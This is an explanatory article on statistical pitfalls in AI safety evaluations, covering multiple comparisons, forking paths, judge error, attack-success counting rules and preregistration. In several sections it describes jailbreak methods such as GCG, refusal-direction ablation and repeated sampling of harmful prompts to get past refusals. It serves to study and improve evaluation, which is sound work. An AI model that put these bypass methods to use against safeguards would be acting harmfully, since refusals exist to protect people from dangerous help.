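# Multiple comparisons and analytic choices in large AI safety evaluations

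## What a comparative safety evaluation is and how it can mislead

A comparative safety evaluation gives several language models the same set of risky requests and compares how often each one responds harmfully. Many evaluations also vary the method, which is either an attack meant to get past a model's refusals or a defence meant to block such attacks. Most sort the requests into harm categories such as fraud, violence and harassment. The results form a grid with one cell for each combination of model, method and harm category. Developers cite these results when they release a model, and auditors use them when they advise on deployment, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell note in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026).

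### From prompts to a headline

Evaluators collect each model's responses to a set of prompts. A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another language model, labels each response harmful or safe. The usual score is the harmful-response rate, the share of prompts to which a model gives a response labelled harmful. For attacks, the usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which the judge counts the attack as a success. Evaluators then average the scores over categories or benchmarks to get one figure per model.

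*HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, tested 24 models on five benchmarks covering six kinds of risk. One benchmark is a multiple-choice test of social bias. For the other four, two language models judged the responses and the evaluators averaged their scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average across the five benchmarks. That average weights each benchmark equally, so a benchmark of 100 prompts counts as much as one of 58,492 questions.

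The choice of judge alone can change a score substantially. Khan and Hadfield-Menell collected 13 models' responses to the prompts of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, and scored the same responses with several benchmarks' judges. ForbiddenQuestions' own judge labelled 97% of them unsafe, while the judge from JailbreakBench, which looks for specific harmful detail, labelled about 12% unsafe.

People draw three kinds of claim from a grid. The first is that a particular model is safer, as with Claude 3.5 Sonnet above. The second is that a method works. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared GCG, an attack that adds a computer-optimised string of text to the request, with refusal-direction ablation, which suppresses the internal signal behind a model's refusals. Ablation succeeded far more often under all eight judges tested. The third is that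 a model is weak in a particular harm category, and this can depend on the choice of score. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language safety benchmark, illegal activities had the lowest average unsafe rate of seven categories (18.3%) but the highest average rate of violations that a reader could readily act on (13.3%).

### Confidence intervals, p-values and false positives

A rate measured on a limited number of prompts is uncertain. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), each cell rests on 73 prompts. Llama-3-70B-Instruct gave harmful content for 6 of the 73 (8.2%), with a 95% confidence interval from 3.8% to 16.8%. A confidence interval is a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. The 95% means that if the procedure's assumptions hold and evaluators use it repeatedly, 95% of the intervals it produces will contain the true value. Yu, Engelmann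 and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass-fail proportions, typically reported without an interval.

The smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave no harmful content in its 73 cases. It may be safer than the 70B version, or the difference may be due to chance. If the two models were equally prone to harm, each of the six harmful responses would be as likely to come from one model as from the other, and the chance that all six would come from the same model would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. This is a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real difference and every other assumption behind the test were correct.

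By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. If no real difference exists, a test with this threshold will still give a significant result about 5% of the time, which is called a false positive. People often misread a p-value of 0.03 as a 3% chance that the models are equally safe. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with over 15,000 participants and found misreadings of this sort in every group, including people with substantial statistical training.

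Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that one assumption behind a p-value is that nobody chose which analysis to present based on its result. If someone did, the p-value could be small because of that choice rather than because the models differ.

### How many comparisons a grid contains

An evaluation of 6 models with 5 attack methods and 7 harm categories has 6 × 5 × 7 = 210 cells. Six models form 15 pairs, and each pair can be compared in 35 combinations of method and category, which gives 15 × 35 = 525 comparisons between models. Even if the models were equally safe in every combination, about 26 of these comparisons would be expected to show a significant difference at the 5% level (0.05 × 525 = 26.25). Each of these differences would favor one model, so each of the six would on average look significantly safer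 than a rival in about four comparisons, all of which its developer could truthfully report.

The comparisons overlap, since A against B and A against C use the same data from A. This overlap makes the number of false positives vary more between evaluations, but the average stays at 26. Exact tests on very rare events lower that average somewhat, because they reject a true null hypothesis less than 5% of the time. The same grid also contains 420 comparisons between methods and 630 between categories.

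Statistical correction procedures tighten the significance threshold as the number of tests grows. They require an accurate count, but the number of tests in a published paper can be misleading.

### Forking paths

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions researchers make when collecting and analysing data: when to stop collecting, which observations to exclude, which conditions to compare and which measures to combine. In their 15,000 simulated experiments on pure noise, a researcher free to choose between two outcome measures, add observations, control for gender and drop a condition could find at least one significant result 61% of the time. Using language models to annotate data adds the choice of model, and *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) shows that equally accurate models can lead researchers to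 different scientific conclusions.

The simulated researcher tries several analyses and reports one that worked. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that the problem arises even when the researcher runs a single test. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect, so it depends on what the researcher would have done with data that did not occur. If the researcher fixes the analytic choices φ before seeing the data y, for instance by preregistration (a dated public record of the plan), the test is T(y; φ) and its 5% error rate holds. If the choices depend on the data, the test is T(y; φ(y)), and the error rate has to be averaged over every analysis the data might have led to.

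Suppose an evaluator compares two equally safe models in two independent harm categories, sees which category has the wider gap, and tests only that one at the 5% level. Although she runs only one test, it comes out significant whenever either category would have, so her false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, the same as if she had tested both and reported the more significant result.

Gelman and Loken's best-known example is a 2011 paper by the psychologist Daryl Bem, who reported evidence of extrasensory perception. In his first experiment, 100 students guessed which side of a screen would show a picture before the computer had chosen the side. They were right 53.1% of the time for erotic pictures (p = 0.01) and did no better than chance for the others. Gelman and Loken listed other results that would have supported the theory just as well: success on all the pictures, success on only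 the non-erotic ones (because the erotic ones were distracting), improvement over the session (learning), decline over the session (fatigue), or a difference between men and women. Bem and two co-authors replied that earlier work had pointed specifically to erotic images and that Bem had not explored the data. Gelman and Loken accepted this account of his motives. They argued that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones, and that even a significantly *worse* score on erotic pictures could have fitted the theory, because arousal might interfere with precognition.

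Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, later repeated the experiment in many laboratories under a preregistered protocol. A panel of 15 proponents and 14 opponents of Bem's interpretation had agreed on the protocol. Participants guessed right 49.89% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. This failure to replicate is consistent with Gelman and Loken's diagnosis but doesn't show that it is the right one, because the new protocol also guarded against other biases.

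Some statistical theorists reject the argument. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) holds that forking paths raise the error rate only for a joint claim covering all the paths, and that a researcher who draws a conclusion from one test alone keeps the 5% rate. Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, says the answer depends on the approach to inference. The objection has some force for narrow claims, such as "model A gave fewer harmful responses than model B to these fraud prompts under this judge". It does little to support "model A is safer", because a gap in any of several categories would have led to the same claim. Even the narrow claim is doubtful if the evaluator chose fraud because its gap was wide. In the two-category case above, the reported test is significant 9.75% of the time whichever category it concerns.

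### An invented study

Gelman (2018) argues in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* that choices about cleaning and coding data create forking paths, just as the choice of statistical test does. A hypothetical safety study shows how this can happen to careful researchers.

A team compares an old and a new version of a model and expects the new one to be safer. It uses 100 prompts in each of seven harm categories. A judge scores each response from 1 to 5, and the team at first counts scores of 3 or more as harmful. The first result is disappointing because the rate of harmful responses is 14.0% for the old version and 12.3% for the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

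Then the team reads some responses. A length limit cut off 26 of them mid-sentence, and the team excludes these because it seems wrong to judge an incomplete answer. Twenty of the 26 came from the new model. Next, the team finds that many responses with a score of 3 contain only general information found in any encyclopedia, so it raises the threshold to 4. Last, it looks for the category that matters most in practice and chooses fraud, a common misuse, where the gap happens to be wide.

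| Analysis | Old model | New model | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All responses, threshold 3 | 98 of 700 (14.0%) | 86 of 700 (12.3%) | 0.34 |
| Cut-off responses excluded | 96 of 694 (13.8%) | 76 of 680 (11.2%) | 0.14 |
| Threshold raised to 4 | 66 of 694 (9.5%) | 47 of 680 (6.9%) | 0.08 |
| Fraud only | 17 of 99 (17.2%) | 6 of 97 (6.2%) | 0.017 |

The headline result is that the new model gives almost two-thirds less help with fraud. Across the other six categories combined, the two versions are close, at 8.2% and 7.0%.

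The team did not search for a significant result. It may have computed only the last p-value, and it can defend each step. But its choices could have been different if the data had been different. If most of the cut-off responses had come from the old model, the team might well have kept them, reasoning that a user would have seen the harmful part anyway. Partial help would have seemed worth counting if the gap had appeared among the responses with a score of 3. If the gap had appeared in privacy, that would have been the main finding. Two exclusion rules, two thresholds and seven categories make 28 possible analyses. If the categories are independent, the choice of category alone raises the chance of a significant gap in at least one of them from 5% to 30% (1 − 0.95⁷).

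The exclusion rule also biases the comparison in favor of the more compliant model, because long, detailed answers are the most likely to hit a length limit and to be harmful. Kaiyom and colleagues encountered a similar problem when they tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge. It returned a usable grade for only 73% of one weak model's responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, mostly because it refused to grade harmful text. Dropping the ungraded responses would have made that model look safer than it was.

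### Chance, multiplicity and measurement

These examples involve three sources of error, and correcting one may not correct the others. Wan and colleagues' data contain all three. They used GCG to attack Llama-2 and Llama-3 on 520 requests each, and had eight automated judges and one human annotator label the same responses.

Under the human labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama-2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama-3 (p = 0.66). A gap that small could easily be due to chance. Collecting more data would reduce this uncertainty, and a confidence interval would show how much remains.

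Under the HarmBench judge, however, Llama-2 was the more vulnerable model, at 4.4% against 1.9% (p = 0.03). With eight judges, such a gap had several chances to appear, and it was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. Rather than correct for multiple tests, Gelman prefers to present the whole grid and estimate its cells together in one model.

A third judge, OpenAI's moderation classifier, reversed the order, flagging 3.5% of Llama-2 responses and 7.7% of Llama-3 responses. This difference remained significant after the correction, but it was misleading, at least by the human labels, which Wan and colleagues offer as a reference and not as ground truth. The classifier processes a response without the request, and it had flagged refusals that mention bombs. Of the 40 or so Llama-3 responses it flagged, 34 were not harmful under the human labels, and a simple word-matching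 rule identified 32 of those as refusals. More prompts would only have narrowed the interval around 7.7%. It helps to decide what the score should measure, check the judge against that, and test whether the conclusion holds under other defensible choices. Multiverse analysis does this last step systematically.

Some analytic choices change what is measured without being mistakes. Wan and colleagues found that the attack succeeded 4.6% of the time when they counted scores of 3 or more on a five-point scale as harmful, but only 1.3% of the time when they counted just the top score. More data cannot show which cutoff is right, so evaluators have to say whether their claim includes partial help or only the worst responses.

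## Stating the claim and checking that the scores can be compared

The claim "model A is safer than model B" doesn't specify the decisions that give a safety score its meaning. To check it, a reader has to know which requests it covers, under what conditions the models answered them, what counted as harmful (including whether partial help did), and how the evaluators turned labels on single responses into a rate.

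*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) considers two attack methods with success rates of 0.65 and 0.40. Saying that the first rate is higher only describes the test results. Saying that the first method would also succeed more often on other requests is an inference from a sample. Calling it the better method is an evaluation, which also assumes that this success rate is a good indicator of "better". The paper compares this with a drug trial in which 65% of patients on a new drug and 40% on the old one survive for three years. If the 65% were instead a two-year survival rate, the trial would not show that the new drug was better, however many patients it had.

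Chouldechova and colleagues propose two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. Conceptual coherence requires that the quantities behind the two scores be worth comparing. A two-year survival rate and a three-year survival rate, for example, do not meet this condition. Measurement validity requires that each score actually measure its quantity. Both conditions concern rates that somebody wants to compare, whereas much red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior from a system, aims to find failures that nobody had thought of. A single example proves that a failure is possible, and Chouldechova and colleagues do not ask such work to produce a comparable rate.

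### Writing the claim as an estimand

An estimand is the quantity in the world that evaluators want a score to estimate. Drug regulators have a template for specifying one. The FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), a guidance document for trial sponsors, has them name the treatments, the population of patients, the outcome for each patient and the summary they will compare between groups. Only then do they choose a method of estimation. Chouldechova and colleagues specify attacks on language models in a similar way, by a population of harmful requests, the conditions of the test, a criterion of success and a rule for combining single attempts. A claim in this form might read:

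> Model A gives usable instructions in response to a smaller share of English-language requests for help with consumer fraud than model B does, when each request is sent once through the developer's API with default settings and no system prompt.

(A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message.) This claim is much narrower than "model A is safer", but someone could show it to be false.

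The population matters even when every model gets the same prompts. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population, because a claim about the population must also account for chance in which questions were included in the benchmark. The fraud claim above is about a population, so it needs the wider intervals that include this uncertainty.

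Harm categories are also hard to compare because benchmark designers rarely calibrate the difficulty of their prompts. A model may face what Chouldechova and colleagues describe as the equivalent of a beginner's test on adult content and a graduate-level test on hate speech. A higher failure rate in one category may then reflect only how blunt or subtle its prompts are. If the evaluators had sampled both sets of prompts from real conversations, the difference would at least show where the model fails more often in use.

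The same model can score differently under different test conditions. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker targeting Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts without Anthropic's safeguards and 2.09% with them. A table that compares one developer's model with safeguards to another's without them could therefore show a threefold gap between two equally robust models.

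The claim should also specify how to count responses that are cut off or that a judge refuses to grade. These are similar to what the FDA guidance calls "intercurrent events", which happen after treatment starts and affect what a measurement means or whether it exists. A patient stopping the drug is one example. Sponsors decide in advance how to count each event, and they may treat stopping because of side effects as a failure of the drug. The team in the invented study dropped 26 cut-off responses, 20 of them from the new model. If its claim had been about harmful text that reaches a user, it would have kept all 26 and judged whatever text was there.

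The criterion of success needs the most care, because a precise definition can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining an unsafe response as one that contains the word "hibiscus". Any two judges would agree on the labels, but the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety.

### How many tries count as one success

An attack success rate is calculated over goals rather than single attempts, so evaluators need a rule for when several attempts at one goal count as a success. The choice of rule can affect the rate more than the choice of attack.

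Suppose a model gives a harmful response to a prompt with probability p, independently each time. The chance that K responses are all harmless is (1 − p)^K, so the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98.

| Chance of harm per response | 1 response | Any of 10 | Any of 50 | Any of 392 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32% |
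| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |

The figure of 392 comes from Huang and colleagues (2023), who compared their own method, Generation Exploitation, with GCG on Llama 2 13B Chat and reported success rates of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG. For Generation Exploitation, they collected 392 responses to each prompt, used a scoring model to pick the most harmful-looking one, and counted a success if the judge labelled it harmful. For GCG, they collected only one response per prompt. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment, picking a response with the scoring model gave only modestly lower success rates than counting a success whenever the judge labelled any response harmful. The 0.89 is therefore, in effect, the rate at which the judge labelled at least one of 392 responses harmful, while the 0.31 is the rate for a single response.

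The one-response rate behind the 0.89 could have been anywhere from about 0.2%, if each successful prompt had just one harmful response among its 392, to 89%, if every response to those prompts was harmful. GCG's 31% lies within that range, so the published numbers do not show which method was more effective. In the rerun, a single response succeeded about 20% of the time at most settings. That is below 31%, but the two figures come from separate experiments, so they don't show that GCG was more effective either. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 counted attempts as well.

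The any-of-K rate cannbe worked out from the average one-response rate alone, because it also depends on how the risk is spread over prompts. If 20 of 100 prompts always produce harm and the rest never do, the one-response rate and the any-of-49 rate are both 20%. If every prompt has a 20% chance of producing harm each time, the one-response rate is still 20%, but the any-of-49 rate is almost 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this. As they made the model's sampling more random, the one-response rate stayed near 20% except at the most extreme settings, while the any-of-49 rate climbed because many prompts went from practically no chance of producing harm to a small one. Much of the increase in vulnerability that Huang and colleagues had attributed to certain settings therefore came from the counting rule.

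The same mechanism can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A always gives a harmful response to 10% of prompts and never to the others, while model B has a 2% chance of giving one on every prompt. With one response per prompt, A looks five times worse (10% against 2%). If a prompt counts as a failure when any of 50 responses is harmful, B looks six times worse (64% against 10%). Both rates are valid, but it is a mistake to put them in one column because they support different claims. The one-response rate suits a claim about ordinary users who ask once, and the any-of-50 rate suits a claim about someone who keeps trying until the model gives a harmful response.

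*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measures how often models respond differently to the same request. Larsen sent 876 unmodified harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each at different levels of randomness, and used a judge to label every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label, depending on the model. Qwen 3 8B refused 92.5% of the time, so its one-response rate of partial or full help was 7.5%. But 27.7% of its prompts received more than one label, so each of those prompts drew at least one response that was not a refusal. If a prompt counted as a failure when any of its 20 responses gave partial or full help, the rate would be at least 27.7%. Larsen concludes that testing each prompt once is insufficient, which is right for claims about a particular prompt or a persistent user. For an average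 one-response rate over hundreds of prompts, one response to each gives a noisy but unbiased estimate.

Repeated sampling of unmodified prompts also provides a baseline for judging attacks. Chu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 attack methods on eight models, giving each method about 50 tries per prompt but the baseline of unmodified prompts only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 unmodified prompts 50 times each to Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that study, at a setting that makes responses highly variable. At least one response counted as harmful for 83% of prompts. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on this model, and most of the others less than 60%. The judges were not identical, so these scores are only roughly comparable. Even so, asking the same question 50 times may achieve most of what the sophisticated methods appeared to achieve.

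Researchers use the labels for these rules inconsistently, so readers cannot tell from the label which rule a study used. In Chu and colleagues' study, "Top-1" means that each prompt may succeed through a different variant of the attack. In the paper that introduced GPTFuzzer, another attack, it means the success rate of the single best variant across all prompts. If one variant works on half the prompts and another on the other half, the first definition gives 100% and the second 50%.

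### Prompts that are not harmful

Two scores may have the same estimand and still be poor measurements of it. Chu and colleagues wrote ten prompts for each of 16 kinds of violation drawn from providers' usage policies. Without any attack, models complied with 31% to 52% of the prompts overall, and with 80% to 94% in some categories. These rates may be high because some prompts don't violate the policies, rather than because the models were very unsafe. For example, one prompt in the adult content category is "How do adult content creators manage their online presence?", and no reasonable reading of a usage policy forbids a model to answer that.

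Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 0.80 for prompts on political activities and concluded that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were failing to uphold an explicit prohibition. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts in this category against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying would clearly have broken the policy for only one prompt. Seven were borderline and two were clearly not violations. Many asked whether the model *could* do something, such as write campaign emails, without giving it enough detail to do so.

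Such prompts can also distort comparisons between models. If one model refuses all ten prompts and another refuses only the clear violation, they score 0% and 90%, although neither did anything clearly forbidden. The score then measures willingness to answer awkward questions, and the more helpful model looks more dangerous. The 0.83 from repeated sampling has the same weakness because it comes from the same 160 prompts, and the 0.88 beside it has this weakness too.

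### When the judge makes different mistakes on different models

A judge's errors are of two kinds. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly harmful responses that it labels harmful, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmful. If a model's true rate of harm is α, the judge correctly flags a share TPR × α of all responses and wrongly flags a share FPR × (1 − α). Adding the two gives

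expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on two models, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by (TPR − FPR). The gap shrinks, but the order stays the same as long as the judge is better than chance. The trouble starts when the error rates differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true rate of 0.5 and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Their figures imply the following error rates:

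| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True rate of harm | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected measured rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

For system B the sum is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60, and for system A it is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. The judge is equally accurate on both, but it errs towards "harmful" on B and towards "harmless" on A, so two equally safe systems score 14 points apart.

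When harmful responses are rare, most of the responses a judge flags can be false positives. If two models each have a true rate of 1%, a judge might catch 90% of the harmful responses from either but wrongly flag 5% of the first model's harmless responses and 2% of the second's. The measured rates would then be 5.9% and 2.9%. The second model would appear to produce harmful responses half as often, and about 85% of the responses flagged for the first would be harmless.

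Judges make different mistakes on different models. In Wan and colleagues' data, for example, OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged Llama-3's refusals. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a finding by Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) that two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for harm but rarely made this mistake on other models. Errors can also vary with the attack. Some attacks add nonsense text to a request, which may lead a model to ramble, and common judges tend to count certain kinds of made-up answers as successes.

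Using one judge for every model is therefore not enough to make their scores comparable. The table above is a counterexample to the claim in NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI bodies, that using the same criteria and graders ensures a comparison of the outputs themselves. The guidance, which does not cover adversarial testing, also recommends checking the judge against human labels on a representative sample. This helps, but a pooled sample could miss the difference between systems A and B. Chouldechova and colleagues ask evaluators to report the judge's performance separately for each model and, where it matters, each attack method.

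With those figures, evaluators can undo the bias. Solving the formula for α gives

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR),

a correction from epidemiology that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to language-model judges. For system A it gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5, and for system B (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5. But hand-labelling is expensive, and it is tempting to estimate the error rates on one model and reuse them. With A's error rates, system B comes out at (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.73, so the "correction" widens the false gap from 14 points to 23.

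Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that this amplification grows as TPR − FPR shrinks. On biology questions from a knowledge test, one judge had a TPR − FPR of 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on another's, barely better than guessing. A correction with shared error rates then produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Fiedler studied whether answers were correct, not whether they were harmful, but the algebra is the same. He advises estimating TPR − FPR separately for each model before trusting a corrected comparison, and treating every estimate with caution where this difference is small.

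### Why correcting for many tests does not help

The gap between systems A and B would survive a correction for multiple comparisons, as would the moderation classifier's gap between Llama-2 and Llama-3, because the judge would flag more of B's responses in any new sample. With 1,000 prompts per system, the difference between 0.60 and 0.46 has a p-value below one in a billion. A strict correction for the grid of 525 comparisons described earlier would lower the threshold only from 0.05 to about 0.0001. The difference between an any-of-392 rate and a one-response rate would also survive, as would a difference in willingness to answer harmless questions, because in all these cases the test correctly detects a difference, but in the wrong quantity.

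### Checking a published table

The first thing to look for is how many responses were tried for each success, which a paper may not report. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define attack success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their released code. NIST also notes that reports of model performance often lack details needed to assess validity. Rows in a results table can't be compared if the number of responses differs between them. This is a particular concern for the row of unmodified prompts, which often uses one response while every attack uses dozens.

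If that row shows a model with a good safety record complying with most unmodified prompts in a category, the prompts may be harmless. Reading ten of them to check takes a few minutes. The methods section should report whether all models had the same system prompt, safeguards and length limit, and what happened to responses the judge could not grade.

A single accuracy figure for the judge, pooled over models, doesn't show whether its errors favor one of them. Without separate figures, a reader can still work out how large a difference in error rates would explain the result. When harm is rare, a difference of about three percentage points in the judge's false positive rate is enough to produce a three-point gap between two models. A difference of that size is plausible if the judge's overall error rate is 10% or 20%.

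A reader can sometimes repair one of these faults. If the evaluators have published a label for every response, anyone can use the 392 labels behind an any-of-392 rate to compute a one-response rate. Most published results do not allow this. Chouldechova and colleagues tried to reanalyse existing logs for their own case study, but the logs were insufficient and they had to run the experiments again.

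## Fixing the analysis before seeing the results

An evaluator who has stated a precise claim can still decide, after seeing the scores, which responses to exclude, where to set the threshold for harm and which category to report. Preregistration prevents this by requiring her to record these decisions before collecting any data. Psychologists adopted the practice after finding that many published results in their field could not be replicated.

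### A result that could not be true

Simmons and colleagues, whose simulated researcher found false positives 61% of the time, also ran real experiments for their 2011 paper. They reported one of them as follows. Twenty undergraduates listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental song, then gave their date of birth and their father's age. After adjustment for father's age, the students who had heard the Beatles were on average 20.1 years old and the others 21.5 (p = 0.040). A song cannot change when someone was born, so the result was a false positive, even though every statement in the report was true.

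The report left a lot out. The team had tested 34 students, some of whom had heard a third song. The team had also asked ten other questions, including ones about the students' political orientation and the square root of 100. It had looked at the results after about every ten students and had not decided in advance when to stop. Without the adjustment for father's age, the gap was 0.9 years and the p-value was 0.33.

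In the simulations, each kind of freedom on its own raises the false-positive rate above 5%. The rate is 9.5% when researchers can choose between two correlated outcome measures or average them, 7.7% when they can add ten observations per group if the first test isn't significant, 11.7% when they can choose whether to adjust for gender, and 12.6% when they can drop one of three conditions. Checking more often raises the rate further. A researcher who starts with 10 observations per group, tests after each new one, and stops at significance or at 50 finds a nonexistent effect 22% of the time. An evaluator who watches a running count of harmful responses and stops when the gap looks convincing inflates the false-positive rate in the same way.

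Simmons and colleagues rejected a stricter significance threshold as a remedy because nobody can tell how many choices contributed to a given result. In 2011 they instead asked authors to fix a stopping rule in advance, disclose every measure and condition, and report results with and without any exclusions or adjustments. In *False-Positive Citations* (2018), they emphasized preregistration most. A preregistered plan also records the number of planned tests, which is needed to correct for multiple comparisons.

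### Three ways to check a published result

The Beatles study showed that false positives are easy to produce, but not how common they are. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. The teams used the original materials where they could, asked the original researchers to review each protocol, and registered it before collecting data. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. The average effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20. A failed replication doesn't prove that the original was a false positive, since the new study may have missed a real effect or changed a condition that mattered.

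A larger project called SCORE, which involved 865 researchers and covered social and behavioral science papers from 2009 to 2018, published its main results in April 2026. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) distinguishes three checks that people often confuse. Reproducibility means getting the same result from the same data with the same analysis. Robustness means getting a similar result from the same data with a different reasonable analysis. Replicability means getting a similar result from new data. The 2015 project tested replicability, although its title uses the word "reproducibility".

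Reproducibility should be the easiest of these to achieve, but data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. Of the 143 papers that SCORE could test, 54% reproduced precisely and 74% at least approximately. Among papers whose original researchers had shared both data and code, 77% reproduced precisely.

In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland et al. (2026) took one claim from each of 100 studies and gave each claim, with its original data, to at least five analysts, who each chose their own analysis. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same effect size as the original to within 0.05 on Cohen's d, a scale on which researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect. With a tolerance four times as wide, 57% did. Conclusions agreed more often than effect sizes. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24%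 found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. For 34 of the 100 claims, all the analysts reached the original conclusion.

These figures have biases in both directions. Aczel and colleagues left out studies whose original results they could not reproduce. The analysts had access to the published paper, which may have steered them towards its method. But some analysts may have wanted to find a different result.

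In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) retested 274 claims from 164 papers, using samples large enough to detect the original effects almost every time. About half replicated (55% of the claims, or 49% of the papers), and the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the retests. Some decline was to be expected because the team had picked only positive results, and results that passed the significance threshold partly by chance tend to shrink when retested.

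In a safety evaluation, rerunning the scoring code on the saved responses checks reproducibility. Scoring the same responses with another defensible judge or threshold checks robustness, and sending the models new prompts of the same kind checks replicability. A result can pass one check and fail another. According to the Center for Open Science, the measures of credibility in SCORE were only weakly related.

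### What carries over to safety evaluations

In the study by Aczel and colleagues, nearly half of the claims from experiments survived every reanalysis, compared with less than a third of the claims from observational data. A safety evaluation is closer to an experiment because the evaluator controls the prompts and settings, so the SCORE percentages are not a forecast for AI safety. But some of the causes of psychology's problems also exist in safety evaluations, and one of them is worse there.

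Recruiting human participants is slow and expensive, which kept many psychology samples small but also limited how many versions of a study anyone could try. Vaccaro (2026) points out in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that running another configuration of a language-model experiment takes seconds and costs pennies. An evaluator therefore has less excuse for a small sample and can regenerate the data to check a surprising result, but she can also try twenty system prompts and report only one. If the models are equally safe and the twenty tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

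Ordinary machine-learning benchmarks are also easy to rerun, but Vaccaro argues that their fixed test sets and standard metrics leave researchers less to choose. Safety benchmarks usually have fixed prompts too, but researchers can often still choose the judge, the threshold, the number of tries and the system prompt. This gives them more freedom than they would have with a benchmark that has a single right answer to each question.

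Psychologists normally finish writing a questionnaire before the first participant arrives, but evaluators often revise their prompts while reading a model's outputs, which makes it hard to separate the pilot from the experiment. This can bias a comparison between models. If a team refines an attack against model A until it works and then tries it on model B, A will tend to look more vulnerable.

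Replication can also be harder than in psychology. A psychologist can recruit new people years later, but nobody outside the developer can query a model that the developer has withdrawn. A provider may also change a model's behavior without changing its name. The saved responses are then the only evidence left, so Vaccaro encourages researchers to archive complete logs. This problem doesn't arise for models with downloadable weights if someone keeps the exact files.

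### Vaccaro's list of choices

Vaccaro writes about experiments that treat models as participants, for example in economic games, but her list of 31 choices applies to safety evaluations with little change.

| Stage | Choices that a researcher could make after seeing results |
| --- | --- |
| Selecting the model | Model family; version; sampling settings; limits on tokens, turns and time; fine-tuned or base model |
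| Setting up its environment | Memory; tools and sandbox; what goes in the system message; number and roles of agents; timing and batching of requests |
| Writing prompts | Wording; worked examples; amount of context; retrieved documents; order of instructions |
| Designing the experiment | Tasks; test items; number of responses per condition |
| Processing responses | Coding rules; treatment of refusals; what counts as a valid response; retries |
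| Analysing | Definition of the outcome; averaging; statistical test; adjustments; number of metrics tried; exclusions |
| Reporting | Which models, prompts and conditions to mention; whether to present a discovery as a prediction; whether to disclose pilot studies |

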